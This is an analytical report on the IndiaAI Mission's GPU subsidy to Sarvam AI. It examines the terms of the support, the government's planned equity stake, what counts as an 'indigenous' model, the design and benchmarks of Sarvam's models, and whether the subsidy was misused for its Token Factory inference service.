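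The Mission's main control under the call is that it releases support, as cash or credits for GPU time, in stages that depend on progress. It can withhold the next stage from a developer that falls behind, but it has less power over a company that has already finished its model and used its GPU hours.

Several terms that would have helped to settle the November argument are missing from the call:

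- which jobs a developer may run on the subsidised GPUs
- whether it must publish the finished model's weights
- what usage records it must keep or hand over
- whether the government may audit it
- whether the government can recover support already given (a clawback)

The call also doesn't restrict what else a supported company may sell, but binding terms normally come after a call for proposals. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* promised successful applicants formal funding or investment agreements, where one would expect clauses on audit and recovery. In August 2026 veda.ng still listed the contracts for Sarvam's securities as something it could not verify. An End User Policy for the Mission's computing identifies the groups that can apply and may also set limits on use.

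The agreement matters partly because it may determine whether Sarvam has to release its models openly. The announcement *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes Sarvam's task as developing an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Sarvam later published the weights of its 105B model, perhaps because a contract required it, because the government had asked, or because free weights attract developers. If no contract required it, Sarvam could keep the weights of its next subsidised model private.

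### The government's stake

The call let the Mission invest in the company's shares after its first support, on terms agreed by both sides. In June 2026 the Economic Times reported that the government expected to hold 1 to 2% of Sarvam. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, the government would pay no cash for the shares because Sarvam had issued it compulsorily convertible debentures in return for the subsidised computing. These would become shares during the company's $300 million funding round.

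A debenture is a certificate of debt. With an ordinary one, the company pays interest and eventually returns the money. The holder of a compulsorily convertible debenture must take shares instead, at a time and price determined by the contract. This is useful for a young company because the two sides don't have to agree on its value at the start and can wait for a later funding round in which outside investors set a price.

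At the round's valuation of $1.5 billion, a stake of 1 to 2% is worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. At roughly ₹92 to the dollar, the subsidy is a little under $11 million, which would buy about 0.7% of the company.

One possible explanation is that the debentures convert at a lower price than the new investors paid, which is common when support comes before a funding round. A subsidy of $11 million would convert to a 1% stake at a valuation of about $1.1 billion, and to 2% at about $540 million. The debentures may also cover more than the first allotment. Or the government may have counted the whole bill of ₹246.71 crore (about $27 million), which would buy 1.8% at the full valuation, within the reported range. This fit is the best evidence for the claim that the Mission paid for everything, but too many other terms are unknown for it to outweigh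 the evidence for a 40% subsidy.

The debentures change the ₹100 example, because if the Mission pays ₹40 of the bill and later receives shares worth ₹40, it has made an investment rather than a gift, and Sarvam's other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Sarvam would still have benefited from getting the computing early, from an investor that did not insist on a price. An official told the Economic Times that support under the Mission has to bring the government some value in return, even when it is not a direct financial investment.

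It is unclear whether the conversion took place. Sarvam completed the funding round in August with another $74 million from Nvidia, Activate, Glade Brook Capital and Gaja Capital, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026). If the June report was right, the debentures should have become shares by then. But veda.ng wrote that same month that it had found no confirmation of any converted percentage. Until a company filing or ministry statement gives a percentage, the stake is best treated as planned.

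A holding of this size would give the government a small interest in Sarvam's profits, including any from Token Factory, but no control over what the company sells. MeitY, whose top civil servant cleared Sarvam in November, also runs the Mission.

### Sarvam's share of the Mission's computing

The news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals on the Mission's compute portal, updated to 8 October 2026. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite its findings. Companies building foundation models received ₹10.58 billion, or 83%, of the ₹12.75 billion in committed subsidies, through 16 approvals. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows received ₹101.4 million, or 0.8%, and some researchers got ₹18. Everyone else, including startups that build applications on other people's models, received less than 4%.

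According to ThePrint's headline, nine model builders account for the 16 approvals, so the average builder received about ₹118 crore. Sarvam's reported ₹98.68 crore is slightly below that, and makes up 9% of the money for model builders and 8% of all the subsidies. If the Mission paid Sarvam's whole bill, those shares rise to 23% and 19%, and any later allotment would raise them further. On the reported figure, Sarvam is one of several large recipients and does not dominate the scheme, despite its prominence in the November debate.

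Some concentration is unavoidable in a programme that pays for training large models. A researcher may need one GPU for a week, while Sarvam needed 4,096 for half a year. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan make the stronger complaint that independent researchers and small companies struggle to get access at all.

These totals are also commitments, not money spent. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, described more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as already disbursed in early February 2026, over 85% of it for Indian generative models. But IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore for all its work from the Mission's start to 9 February, according to the parliamentary reply that veda.ng cites, so most of the ₹1,100 crore must have been approved but not yet paid. Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore may also include money approved but not yet paid.

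It is also unclear whether Sarvam's allocation left fewer GPUs for researchers. According to a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, reported by The Economic Times, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs across the whole scheme, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs may well have meant a longer wait for others in May 2025, when Yotta was still waiting for about half of its chips. But with most of the committed chips unassigned, the approval process is a more likely reason than Sarvam's allocation for a researcher's application to fail or stall.

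## Indigenous models: what the support was meant to produce

Amar Ujala reported that the government defended Sarvam in November by distinguishing government support for developing indigenous models from the company's commercial services. For "indigenous", the newspaper used the Hindi word *swadeshi*, also the name of the early twentieth-century campaign to replace British cloth with Indian. The defence depends on what counts as an indigenous model, a term officials have used far more often than they have explained.

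### The government's definition

The Mission issued its January 2025 call for proposals to "establish indigenous AI models", according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. The closest it came to defining "indigenous" was MeitY's announced condition that the models "must be trained on Indian datasets" so that they would suit the country's languages and culture. The judging criteria covered the team, technical approach, timetable, likely uses, ethics and money, but not how much of the model had to originate in India.

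Abhishek Singh, who led IndiaAI at the time, clarified some of the rules when he took applicants' questions. Outlook Business reported that applicants could build on an existing open-source model if they convinced the Mission's experts. When someone asked whether a foreign company could apply, Singh replied that a consortium could, but that it would have to become a single entity after selection and that entity must belong to India, according to Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems*. It is unclear whether the entity only has to be registered in India or also has to be owned by Indians. Sarvam is based in Bengaluru and has Nvidia among its shareholders.

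Under these rules, a model is indigenous if an Indian entity develops it with Indian data, even when it starts from a foreign model. This definition is looser than the word suggests and than what Sarvam promised. When the government selected the company, Sarvam AI's *The Government of India selects Sarvam to build India's sovereign Large Language Model* (2025) described an "indigenous foundational model from scratch", which Indian talent would build in India on local infrastructure. Officials then adopted the stronger language. In February 2026, PIB described Sarvam's platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". In July, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament about 20 "indigenous sovereign" proposals and named Sarvam's two models among the notable ones, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

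Other parts of the government use the terms differently. In a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, which is not formal policy, Jain and Thakur count as indigenous a model that the IT company Tech Mahindra introduced with Nvidia. The Indian Navy is much stricter. In *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a notice from the defence ministry's innovation programme, iDEX, the Navy seeks a "fully sovereign" model whose weights, source code and training data it would exclusively own. Naval staff must be able to retrain the model without the supplier. The winner would get its GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission, and the notice describes that access as free, which fits the claim that model builders pay nothing.

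Someone who calls a model indigenous could therefore mean any of five things:

- The developer trained the parameters from scratch, starting from random numbers instead of another model's files.
- The training data came from India or was in Indian languages.
- An Indian team did the work.
- The work ran on Indian hardware.
- Indians control the result, so nobody abroad can withdraw it or stop them from changing it.

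The government put the second in writing. Singh's answers touched on the third and relaxed the first.

### What Sarvam delivered

Sarvam presented its 105B model at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It then published the weights of that model and the smaller Sarvam 30B on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on AIKosh, the Mission's platform for datasets and models. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open-Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reports that Raghavan had promised to do this and that Singh had said all the language models the government sponsored would be public. The company uses Sarvam 30B for its telephone agents and Sarvam 105B for its chat assistant, Indus.

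Both models use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention step, where a token draws on earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. In most layers, a mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. Sarvam's models have 128 experts in each of these layers. For each token, a router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token.

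This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Sarvam 30B has 2.4 billion parameters active for each token, about 8% of its total, so the GPU does roughly as much arithmetic as for an ordinary model of 2.4 billion parameters. The GPU still needs enough memory for all 30 billion, because the next token may go to different experts. Sarvam AI does not say in its release post how many parameters are active in the 105B model.

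Mixtures of experts can fail during training in a way that ordinary models cannot. If the router selects a few experts more often early on, those experts get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more often and the rest learn almost nothing. Sarvam reduced this risk by scoring each expert independently, rather than making them compete for shares of a fixed total as the traditional method does. It also added a correction that evens out how often the router uses each expert.

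Sarvam trained its models' parameters "from scratch", but many of the ideas came from elsewhere. Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in compressed form so that long prompts use less memory. Sarvam's reinforcement learning is based on GRPO, another DeepSeek method, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Sarvam combined it with an objective inspired by CISPO, a method from another Chinese company, MiniMax. The Chinese companies had published these methods for others to use. Laboratories everywhere borrow from each other in this way, and an Indian model with no Chinese influence would have been worse.

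### The training data

Sarvam trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion. The text included code, web pages, mathematics, specialised material and a multilingual collection that focused on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam says these languages took up a "substantial portion" of the training budget but gives no percentage. It weighted the final mixture towards reasoning, factual accuracy and software.

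Some of the data was foreign. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists the company's Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam also generated synthetic text for every category. It took many of its practice questions for later training from open datasets and wrote the answers internally. None of this breaks the Mission's condition, because the call set no minimum share of Indian data. A model trained only on Indian text would have far less code and science to learn from.

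Sarvam's clearest adaptation to India is its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers designed mainly for English often break a word in Odia or Santali into many pieces. Sarvam built one for all 22 of India's scheduled languages (those listed in the constitution), which use 12 scripts. If one tokenizer needs six tokens for a word and another needs two, a model using the second reads and writes the word in a third of the steps, and a customer who pays by the token pays for a third as many. Sarvam 105B is therefore cheaper for work in Indian languages than its price per million tokens suggests.

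### How the models compare

Sarvam AI published test scores comparing its 105B model with several others. The table shows results on seven tests for the 105B model, GLM-4.5-Air (a Z.ai model of almost the same size) and DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1). Higher scores are better.

| Test | Task | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 81.7 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
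| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 85.8 | 69.2 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 73.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 49.5 | 21.3 | 3.2 |
| Tau2 | Customer service with tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 62.0 |

These are good results for a first large model. Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on every test here except software repair, and it roughly matches R1-0528, which has more than six times as many parameters. But R1-0528 was about nine months old when Sarvam presented its model, and R1-0528 scored 3.2 on BrowseComp mainly because DeepSeek had not trained it to search the web.

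The smaller model did worse against a newer Chinese rival, GLM 4.7 Flash. Sarvam 30B scored 34.0 on software repair, compared with 59.2 for GLM, and 45.7 on Tau2, compared with 79.5. Sarvam's post also gives two different scores for the 30B model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The score is 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text, but 88.3 is the larger model's score.

Token Factory sells none of these rivals, only newer Chinese models. Sarvam has also upgraded its own model since then, so the published scores don't cover the models customers now choose between. Sarvam's advice to use GLM-5.3 for coding and agents is more useful evidence, since a company has little reason to recommend another model over its own unless the other is better. GLM-5.3 also costs more than 15 times as much per output token, which few people would pay for an equal model. Sarvam 105B is probably well behind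 the larger Chinese models on coding and agent work.

Sarvam's case is stronger in Indian languages, although the evidence again comes from the company itself. It wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 of them general conversation and the rest science, mathematics and coding. It then translated them into 22 languages, each in both the native script and the Latin letters many Indians use when they text, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. To judge usefulness, it used English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

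A quirk of the judge alone is unlikely to explain a lead that large. Still, Gemini may not be a reliable judge of fluency in languages with little text online, such as Santali. Translated prompts also test whether a model can write Tamil more than whether it knows anything about Tamil Nadu. MILU, one of the academic tests that Jain and Thakur describe, comes closer to testing local knowledge. It covers 42 subjects in 11 languages and includes questions from regional and state examinations on local history, festivals and law. Indian customers would learn more from MILU results for every model in the catalogue than from another comparison with DeepSeek R1. Sarvam has published its prompts, so anyone could repeat its test with the current Chinese models.

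### The trillion-parameter model

The model Krishnan gave as a reason for continuing the support is a much bigger project. Kumar said in July that it was meant to be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, according to Kanchwala, who wrote that it would compete directly with the best systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

It would have more than a trillion parameters, almost ten times as many as Sarvam 105B. The cost of training depends more on how many of them are active for each token, which Kumar did not specify in the remarks she quoted. At one byte per parameter, the weights would need at least a terabyte of memory. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so loading the model would require more than one such machine, or newer chips.

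Kumar's six-month estimate ends in late January 2027, and in late November Krishnan said Sarvam was still working on the model. Sarvam has already trained two models from scratch and has hired Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, as an adviser, which is some evidence that it can manage the project. But training a model ten times the size often brings new failures, and Nvidia says Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable even during the earlier month-long training runs.

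The new model also has a different purpose. The Mission called for models that used Indian data to address Indian problems. Indian data is much less useful for a coding and cybersecurity model, because a fault in a Python program is the same in every country. The government can reasonably want a strong Indian coding model, particularly after American export controls cut off access to Fable 5. But the case for that model depends on who trains and controls it, which the call barely addressed.

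### Hard cases

The five requirements give different answers for models that people might call Indian.

| Model | Trained from scratch | Indian data | Indian team | Indian hardware | Indian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | No | Partly | For the later training | No | Yes |
| Sarvam 105B | Yes | Partly | Yes, with Nvidia's help | No | Yes |
| Chinese model, further trained in India | No | Partly | For the later training | No | If the licence allows |
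| Chinese model, unmodified | No | No | No | No | Of the copy only |

Sarvam built its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, by extensively adapting Mistral's parameters. About a third of the examples in its further training were in Indian languages, according to Nvidia. Sarvam produced them by translating 30% of its coding, mathematics and reasoning prompts and half of the others. Mistral released the base model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which it can't revoke. Critics called Sarvam-M unoriginal, but under Singh's rule a proposal for such a model could have qualified for support. Sarvam released the model only about three weeks after its subsidised GPUs arrived, so the Mission's computing probably contributed little to it.

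Whether that should count as indigenous depends on what the public was paying for. If the aim was a useful assistant in Marathi, starting from Mistral's model saves most of the cost and may give a better result. But Indians who adapt an existing model learn only the last stages of training, which matters if the aim was for them to learn how to train large models. They miss the expensive earlier work of choosing trillions of tokens of data and keeping thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. Training from scratch also let Sarvam choose its own tokenizer, which is hard to replace after training. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* describes the Mission as offering money for data and staff as well as computing, which suggests that the government wanted the skills too.

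Sarvam 105B meets that higher standard but would fail a strict requirement for Indian hardware. Sarvam trained it on Nvidia chips connected by Nvidia networking equipment, and used Nvidia's Megatron-LM software to divide the work among them. In one post, Sarvam says it developed every stage of the training pipeline in-house and thanks Nvidia for libraries used in training and serving. Both can be true, since a company can design its own process around someone else's tools. PIB's phrase "entirely in India" is harder to defend unless it refers only to where the work took place.

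The government can't have meant to require Indian chips. The chip types MeitY listed for the Mission in January 2025 all came from four American companies: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon. A hardware test would disqualify every model the Mission supports. It would also fail to distinguish two kinds of foreign dependence. If Nvidia stopped selling to India, Sarvam 105B would keep working on chips already in the country, but the next model might never be trained.

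Suppose an Indian startup downloads Alibaba's Qwen and trains it further on Indian court judgments. On the five requirements, this model is the same as Sarvam-M, except that its base model comes from China instead of France. Anyone who accepts one as indigenous has to accept the other or give a different reason for refusing it. The risk of hidden behaviour in the original parameters and political tension with China could be good reasons, but they concern trust in the supplier and would apply just as well if the startup had done 90% of the training itself.

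DeepSeek's unmodified model on Token Factory is the easiest case to judge, because it does not meet the government's only written condition. DeepSeek chose the data and trained the model for its own purposes. Sarvam controls its copy and could change it, which an Indian customer of ChatGPT cannot do, but hosting the model does not add Indian data or change its parameters.

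## Misuse: what the government concluded and on what grounds

MeitY's position in November was that Token Factory was a separate business and that none of the Mission's support had gone into it improperly. The only evidence it cited for this in any detail was Sarvam's own account. MeitY never claimed that the Mission had paid Sarvam to host DeepSeek's models.

### The two statements

Kumar and Raghavan first gave that account to Bloomberg. Business Standard reported that Raghavan said the chips behind Token Factory were "entirely funded by private money".

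In his later post on X, Kumar wrote that Sarvam served open-weight models "on GPUs we have privately procured, without any government support", according to the ANI story on webindia123. He added that about 20 startups had received subsidised GPUs under the Mission, at a 40% discount, presumably in answer to people who thought Sarvam had received special treatment. He also said that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, which is a reason to host models in India but doesn't show who paid for Sarvam's chips.

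"Privately procured" could mean that Sarvam bought the GPUs or that it rents them. Amar Ujala took it to mean that Sarvam bought them. The Mission's subsidy covers rentals, so GPUs that Sarvam owns would be easy to tell apart from subsidised ones. Rented GPUs would be harder to tell apart, because they could come from the same cloud company as the subsidised ones, and even from the same building.

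Two days after the press picked up Kumar's post, Krishnan told reporters that "we do not see any misuse" of the Mission's support in the service Sarvam was now offering. He based this on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on "the experience that people have". It is unclear what he meant by the second ground. Customers can't tell from using Token Factory who paid for the GPU, so their experience isn't evidence on whether the support was misused. If he meant the industry's experience with similar services, that shows at most that such services are normal.

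The press made Krishnan's remarks sound firmer than they were. He is quoted as saying only that the ministry did not see any misuse. ANI's story opens by saying that the government "has found no misuse", which suggests that someone had looked for it, and Amar Ujala's headline presented this as a clean chit. ANI's story, the fullest account of his remarks, mentions no written order, audit or parliamentary answer.

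The government's statements to parliament about the Mission, such as the one in July that ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission*, came before Token Factory opened. A parliamentary answer about the service would be stronger evidence than a remark to reporters, because officials prepare such answers in writing and a minister who knowingly misleads the house can face breach-of-privilege proceedings.

His conclusion also covered only the service Sarvam now offers. ANI does not quote him on how the company had used its GPU-hours or whether it had met every condition of its support.

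### The argument behind the clearance

Taken together, Kumar's and Krishnan's statements amount to a short argument:

1. The Mission supported Sarvam so that it would build indigenous models.
2. Sarvam built them.
3. Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam procured privately.
4. So Sarvam did not misuse the support.

The Mission's call for proposals and the Indian Startup News report of Sarvam's selection are good evidence of the support's stated purpose. It is less clear that Sarvam could use the GPUs only for training. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes the subsidised capacity as essential for "training and deploying" large models. Deploying a model means running it for users, so if the funding agreement has similar wording, Sarvam may have been entitled to serve at least its own models on subsidised chips. MeitY and Sarvam could clear this up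 by publishing the agreement.

The claim that Sarvam built the models is the easiest to check, because anyone can download and run Sarvam 105B. Whether the model is "indigenous" depends on the definition, but Sarvam did deliver the kind of model the government had asked for.

A finished model does not account for all the GPU-hours, however. Nvidia mentions month-long training runs. If Sarvam's two large models each took 30 days on all 4,096 chips, they used about 5.9 million GPU-hours in total, a third of the 17.7 million in the first allotment. The rest could easily have gone on experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic text, all ordinary parts of building a model, but only usage logs would show whether it did.

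The claim about private GPUs matters most to the argument and has the weakest evidence. Kumar, Raghavan and Krishnan all made or relied on it, but Krishnan was relying on the company, so all three statements come from the same source.

Some circumstances support the government's finding. Sarvam raised about $308 million in 2026, so it could afford its own GPUs. Neither Bordoloi nor Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan presented evidence that Token Factory runs on subsidised chips. The first allotment also probably ran out about a year before the service opened. If Sarvam did use subsidised GPUs for Token Factory, they more likely came from the continuing support for the trillion-parameter model that Krishnan mentioned. He did not say how many GPUs that support includes or whether Sarvam has received them.

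Sarvam's suppliers could check the claim. Yotta supplied the subsidised chips in 2025 and should know which of its machines it billed under the Mission. It provides GPU clusters to companies that train models, including Sarvam, according to Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. But the supplier's name alone would not show whether the computing was subsidised, because one provider may sell both subsidised and ordinary computing. Business Standard reported in October that companies that had successfully bid to supply the Mission's GPUs were likely to offer capacity to firms around the world as well.

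Yotta would not be a neutral witness either. It receives the Mission's payments, has Sarvam as a customer and runs its own service, Shakti Studio, which it calls "an AI Token Factory" and which can bill by the token.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if running Token Factory on subsidised GPUs was the only way to misuse the support. People in the dispute used "misuse" more broadly.

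### Diverted GPUs and broken terms

Diversion is the most literal kind of misuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose Sarvam had used 500 subsidised GPUs for 30 days to serve DeepSeek to paying customers. At the reported subsidy of about ₹56 per GPU-hour, those 360,000 GPU-hours would have meant a public contribution of about ₹2 crore to a commercial service the public never agreed to fund.

Sarvam could run some inference on subsidised GPUs without diverting them from their purpose. It generated synthetic text for its training data, which requires inference, as does testing a model. The Mission may also subsidise inference for other projects, as Outlook Business's unnamed source suggested. An auditor who found inference jobs on Sarvam's subsidised chips would therefore have to find out what they were for. Serving DeepSeek to an insurer in Pune would be hard to explain as part of building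 an Indian model.

Misuse could also mean that Sarvam broke the terms of its support, which is separate from diversion. Sarvam could have run DeepSeek on subsidised chips without breaking any term if the agreement lets it sell spare GPU-hours. It could also have breached the agreement in a way unrelated to Token Factory, such as by missing a deadline for publishing a model's weights, if the agreement set one.

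Krishnan's view is stronger evidence on this question because his ministry runs the Mission and should know what the agreement requires and whether officials have agreed to any exceptions. ANI paraphrased him as seeing "no violation" in Sarvam's running a commercial service alongside its state-backed work, which suggests that the terms allow both. But "no violation" is ANI's wording, and Krishnan doesn't mention the terms in any of his quoted remarks. Outsiders can't check the terms without the agreement.

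Kumar's phrase "without any government support" can be true only of the GPUs that run Token Factory, not of everything in its catalogue. Token Factory sells Sarvam 105B, which he acknowledges the subsidy helped to train, so Sarvam earns money from publicly supported work whenever a customer uses that model. This is not a breach, because the call for proposals expected companies to sell what they built.

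### When a subsidy frees private money

The looser complaint, that the public is subsidising Token Factory "in a way", could hold even if Sarvam diverted no GPUs, because a subsidy frees private money for other uses.

In an example with invented numbers close to the reported ones, training a model costs ₹250 crore, of which the Mission pays ₹100 crore and Sarvam pays ₹150 crore. Whether this leaves Sarvam with extra money depends on what it would have done without the Mission.

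If Sarvam would have trained the same model without the subsidy, it would have spent ₹250 crore of its own money. In that case, the subsidy frees ₹100 crore, which the company can spend on salaries, marketing or GPUs for Token Factory. Sarvam would be buying those GPUs with private money, so Raghavan's statement would be accurate, but the subsidy would still have given the company ₹100 crore more to spend on its commercial service.

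The money freed by the subsidy is what Sarvam would have spent on training without it, minus what the company itself spent on training with it. If Sarvam would not have trained a model without the subsidy, the subsidy frees nothing and draws ₹150 crore of the company's own money into training, which leaves less for everything else.

| What Sarvam would have done without the subsidy (invented, ₹ crore) | Own spending without it | Own spending with it | Money freed |
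|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the same model | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Trained a somewhat smaller model | 180 | 150 | 30 |
| Adapted another company's model | 20 | 150 | None; 130 less for other uses |
| Trained nothing | 0 | 150 | None; 150 less for other uses |

Sarvam might also have trained the same model later. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, describes a standard test for subsidies, which is whether the thing would happen without public money. If it would, he writes, the subsidy mostly makes it happen a few years sooner. He thinks subsidies for computing do badly on this test because competition makes computing cheaper every year whether or not India pays for it. On the invented numbers, Sarvam might have waited until falling prices brought the whole bill to ₹150 crore. In that case, the Mission's ₹100 crore would have freed no money in the end, but India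 would have had its model sooner.

Nobody outside Sarvam knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, though the company's finances give some indication. In May 2025, Agarwal put its funding at $53 million, or about ₹490 crore at ₹92 to the dollar. A training bill of ₹250 crore would have taken about half of that. That month Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a much cheaper adaptation of a Mistral model. It seems unlikely that Sarvam would have trained a model as large as the 105B then entirely at its own expense, so the 2025 subsidy probably freed much less money than its full value.

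The complaint is stronger against the support that Krishnan says will continue. Sarvam raised $308 million (roughly ₹2,800 crore) in 2026, and its founders have publicly committed to a trillion-parameter model, so it might well pay for the training itself if the Mission stopped helping. But the new model will cost far more than the old one, so the subsidy may still determine how large it is or when it arrives.

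Supporters of the company reasonably reply that most business subsidies free some private money. If a state government pays part of the cost of a car factory, the carmaker has more money for its motorcycles, but few people would accuse it of misusing the subsidy as long as it builds the factory. "Misuse" implies that the company broke a duty, and no published term of the Mission required Sarvam to spend its investors' money as it would have without support. Such a term would be hard to enforce, because the company and the ministry could only guess what that spending would have been.

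This effect may even be part of the Mission's purpose. Its call for proposals let developers raise private money and charge for their models. In *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally*, an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, Krishnan called the Mission a "catalyst" and stated the requirement in the title. A company can't compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek on a GPU subsidy alone, so a government with that aim has to want the companies it supports to grow. Its planned stake in Sarvam would also give the public a small share of whatever the freed money earns.

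A company also gains skills from subsidised training, and Token Factory has almost certainly benefited from them. But if the public wanted those skills in India, it would make little sense to fund them and then object when the company used them.

The money that a subsidy frees up for a company is therefore poor grounds for a charge of misuse, though it is a better reason to ask whether the Mission spends well. The public gains little when a subsidy pays for something a company would have done anyway. If Sarvam would have trained its next model at its own expense, the officials who approved the subsidy would be at fault.

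### Krishnan's other points

Krishnan gave several further reasons for being relaxed about Token Factory. Most of them answer other complaints.

He said that AI companies need a revenue model. This explains why Sarvam would want to sell tokens, but it doesn't show which GPUs it used. A company short of revenue also has more reason to cut corners to save money. His point is a better response to the complaint about freed money, because it suggests that the ministry expects the companies it supports to build other businesses.

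He also said several other startups had approached MeitY with comparable offerings. In the remarks ANI reported, he did not name them or say what they wanted. If they had asked whether a company with Mission support could run such a service, and officials had said yes, that would be evidence that Sarvam kept to its terms. If they were only trying to sell their services to the ministry, their approaches show that hosting open-weight models is a common business in India, which Yotta's service already shows.

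Third, he said that government departments themselves use some "harness-based services" of this kind. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of the task and may pass different jobs to different models. ANI took him to mean setups with more than one model. If the government uses Chinese open-weight models itself, condemning Sarvam for selling access to them would be inconsistent. But he did not say which models the departments use, and the government's choice of software has nothing to do with whether Sarvam diverted its GPUs. His remark that open-weight models keep data in the country is about safety, so it doesn't address that question either.

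The remark most relevant to misuse is that the Mission supports Sarvam in building models and is "continuing to support them" while they work on the largest one. This confirms the purpose of the support, but it also means that Sarvam may soon be using subsidised GPUs for training and private ones for Token Factory at the same time, if it isn't already. Diversion would be easier then than in 2025, when the subsidised chips came well before the service. If the ministry wants to repeat its assurance in a year, it should start collecting usage records now.

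### Can the ministry clear a company it funds?

MeitY chose Sarvam, supports its training and has presented its models to parliament as a success of the Mission. The government may also come to own a stake in the company, though probably one too small to sway the ministry. Avoiding embarrassment is the stronger motive, because if Sarvam had misused its support, people would ask why the ministry picked the company and why it hadn't noticed.

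The state is also a customer, and public bodies that depend on a supplier have some reason to hope it avoids trouble. In June, Sarvam told ThePrint that more than 90% of its usage came from revenue-generating business and government enterprises.

The ministry's view still has some value, because a funder loses money when a recipient cheats and can demand records that journalists can't see. Governments routinely check on the organisations they fund, and few people expect an outside body to approve every grant. If MeitY had compared usage logs with invoices and published the result, its interest in the outcome would matter much less, because others could check the work.

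Nothing in Krishnan's remarks indicates that the government independently checked Sarvam's account. If Sarvam had been secretly running Token Factory on subsidised chips, it would have told the ministry that the chips were private, and Krishnan, relying on that, would probably have told reporters much the same thing. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the chips were private.

The government's finding still adds a little to Kumar's post. Sarvam would risk more by lying to the ministry that supports its next model than by lying on X, and officials who had seen evidence against the company would probably have been more guarded. Krishnan also deserves credit for saying where his information came from, which the headlines left out.

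A better reason to think Sarvam did not divert its GPUs is that it had little to gain. In the invented example, 500 GPUs for a month were worth ₹2 crore in subsidy. Even ten times that amount would be under 1% of what Sarvam raised in 2026, and diverting GPUs would have risked the company's place in the Mission, its government contracts and its reputation. Companies sometimes take foolish risks for small sums, but Kumar's account is more likely true than not, even without Krishnan's statement.

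### The records that would settle it

An auditor could test for diversion without reading any customer's prompts. Every modern Nvidia GPU has a unique identifier. The auditor would ask the cloud companies for the identifier of every GPU they billed under the Mission for Sarvam, with dates, and ask Sarvam for the identifier of every GPU that served Token Factory's customers. If no GPU appeared on both lists at the same time, there was no diversion.

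The lists should start with the first paying customer rather than the launch. Sarvam already had heavy traffic on one DeepSeek model when it announced the service, so it must have been running many GPUs for customers before then.

Sarvam could leave machines off its list, so the auditor would need a second check, such as network records from the cloud companies. A training cluster exchanges most of its data among its own GPUs, while machines that serve customers receive a constant stream of small requests from outside. The auditor could also estimate how many GPUs the traffic required and compare that with the number on Sarvam's private invoices, and a large shortfall would need an explanation.

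Other records would answer other questions.

| Record | Who has it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPU allocation and usage logs | Cloud companies, Sarvam | Whether subsidised chips served Token Factory |
| Invoices and payments for private GPUs | Sarvam, its suppliers | Who paid for the chips, and at what price |
| Funding agreement | MeitY, Sarvam | Whether Sarvam broke any term |
| Audited accounts | Sarvam | How much it spent on training and on inference, if itemised |

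The price on the invoices matters because the Mission offers a low rate as well as a subsidy. If Sarvam rented Token Factory's chips at a rate available only through the scheme, it would have had government help even though it paid the whole bill. Kumar's statement implies that Sarvam received no such help.

Public data can't replace these records. The Mission's compute portal lists approvals and the subsidies committed to them, which let ThePrint show who received the most. The total that the government gave parliament in August, reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, counts GPU-hours sanctioned. Neither source would distinguish hours that Sarvam used for training from any it diverted.

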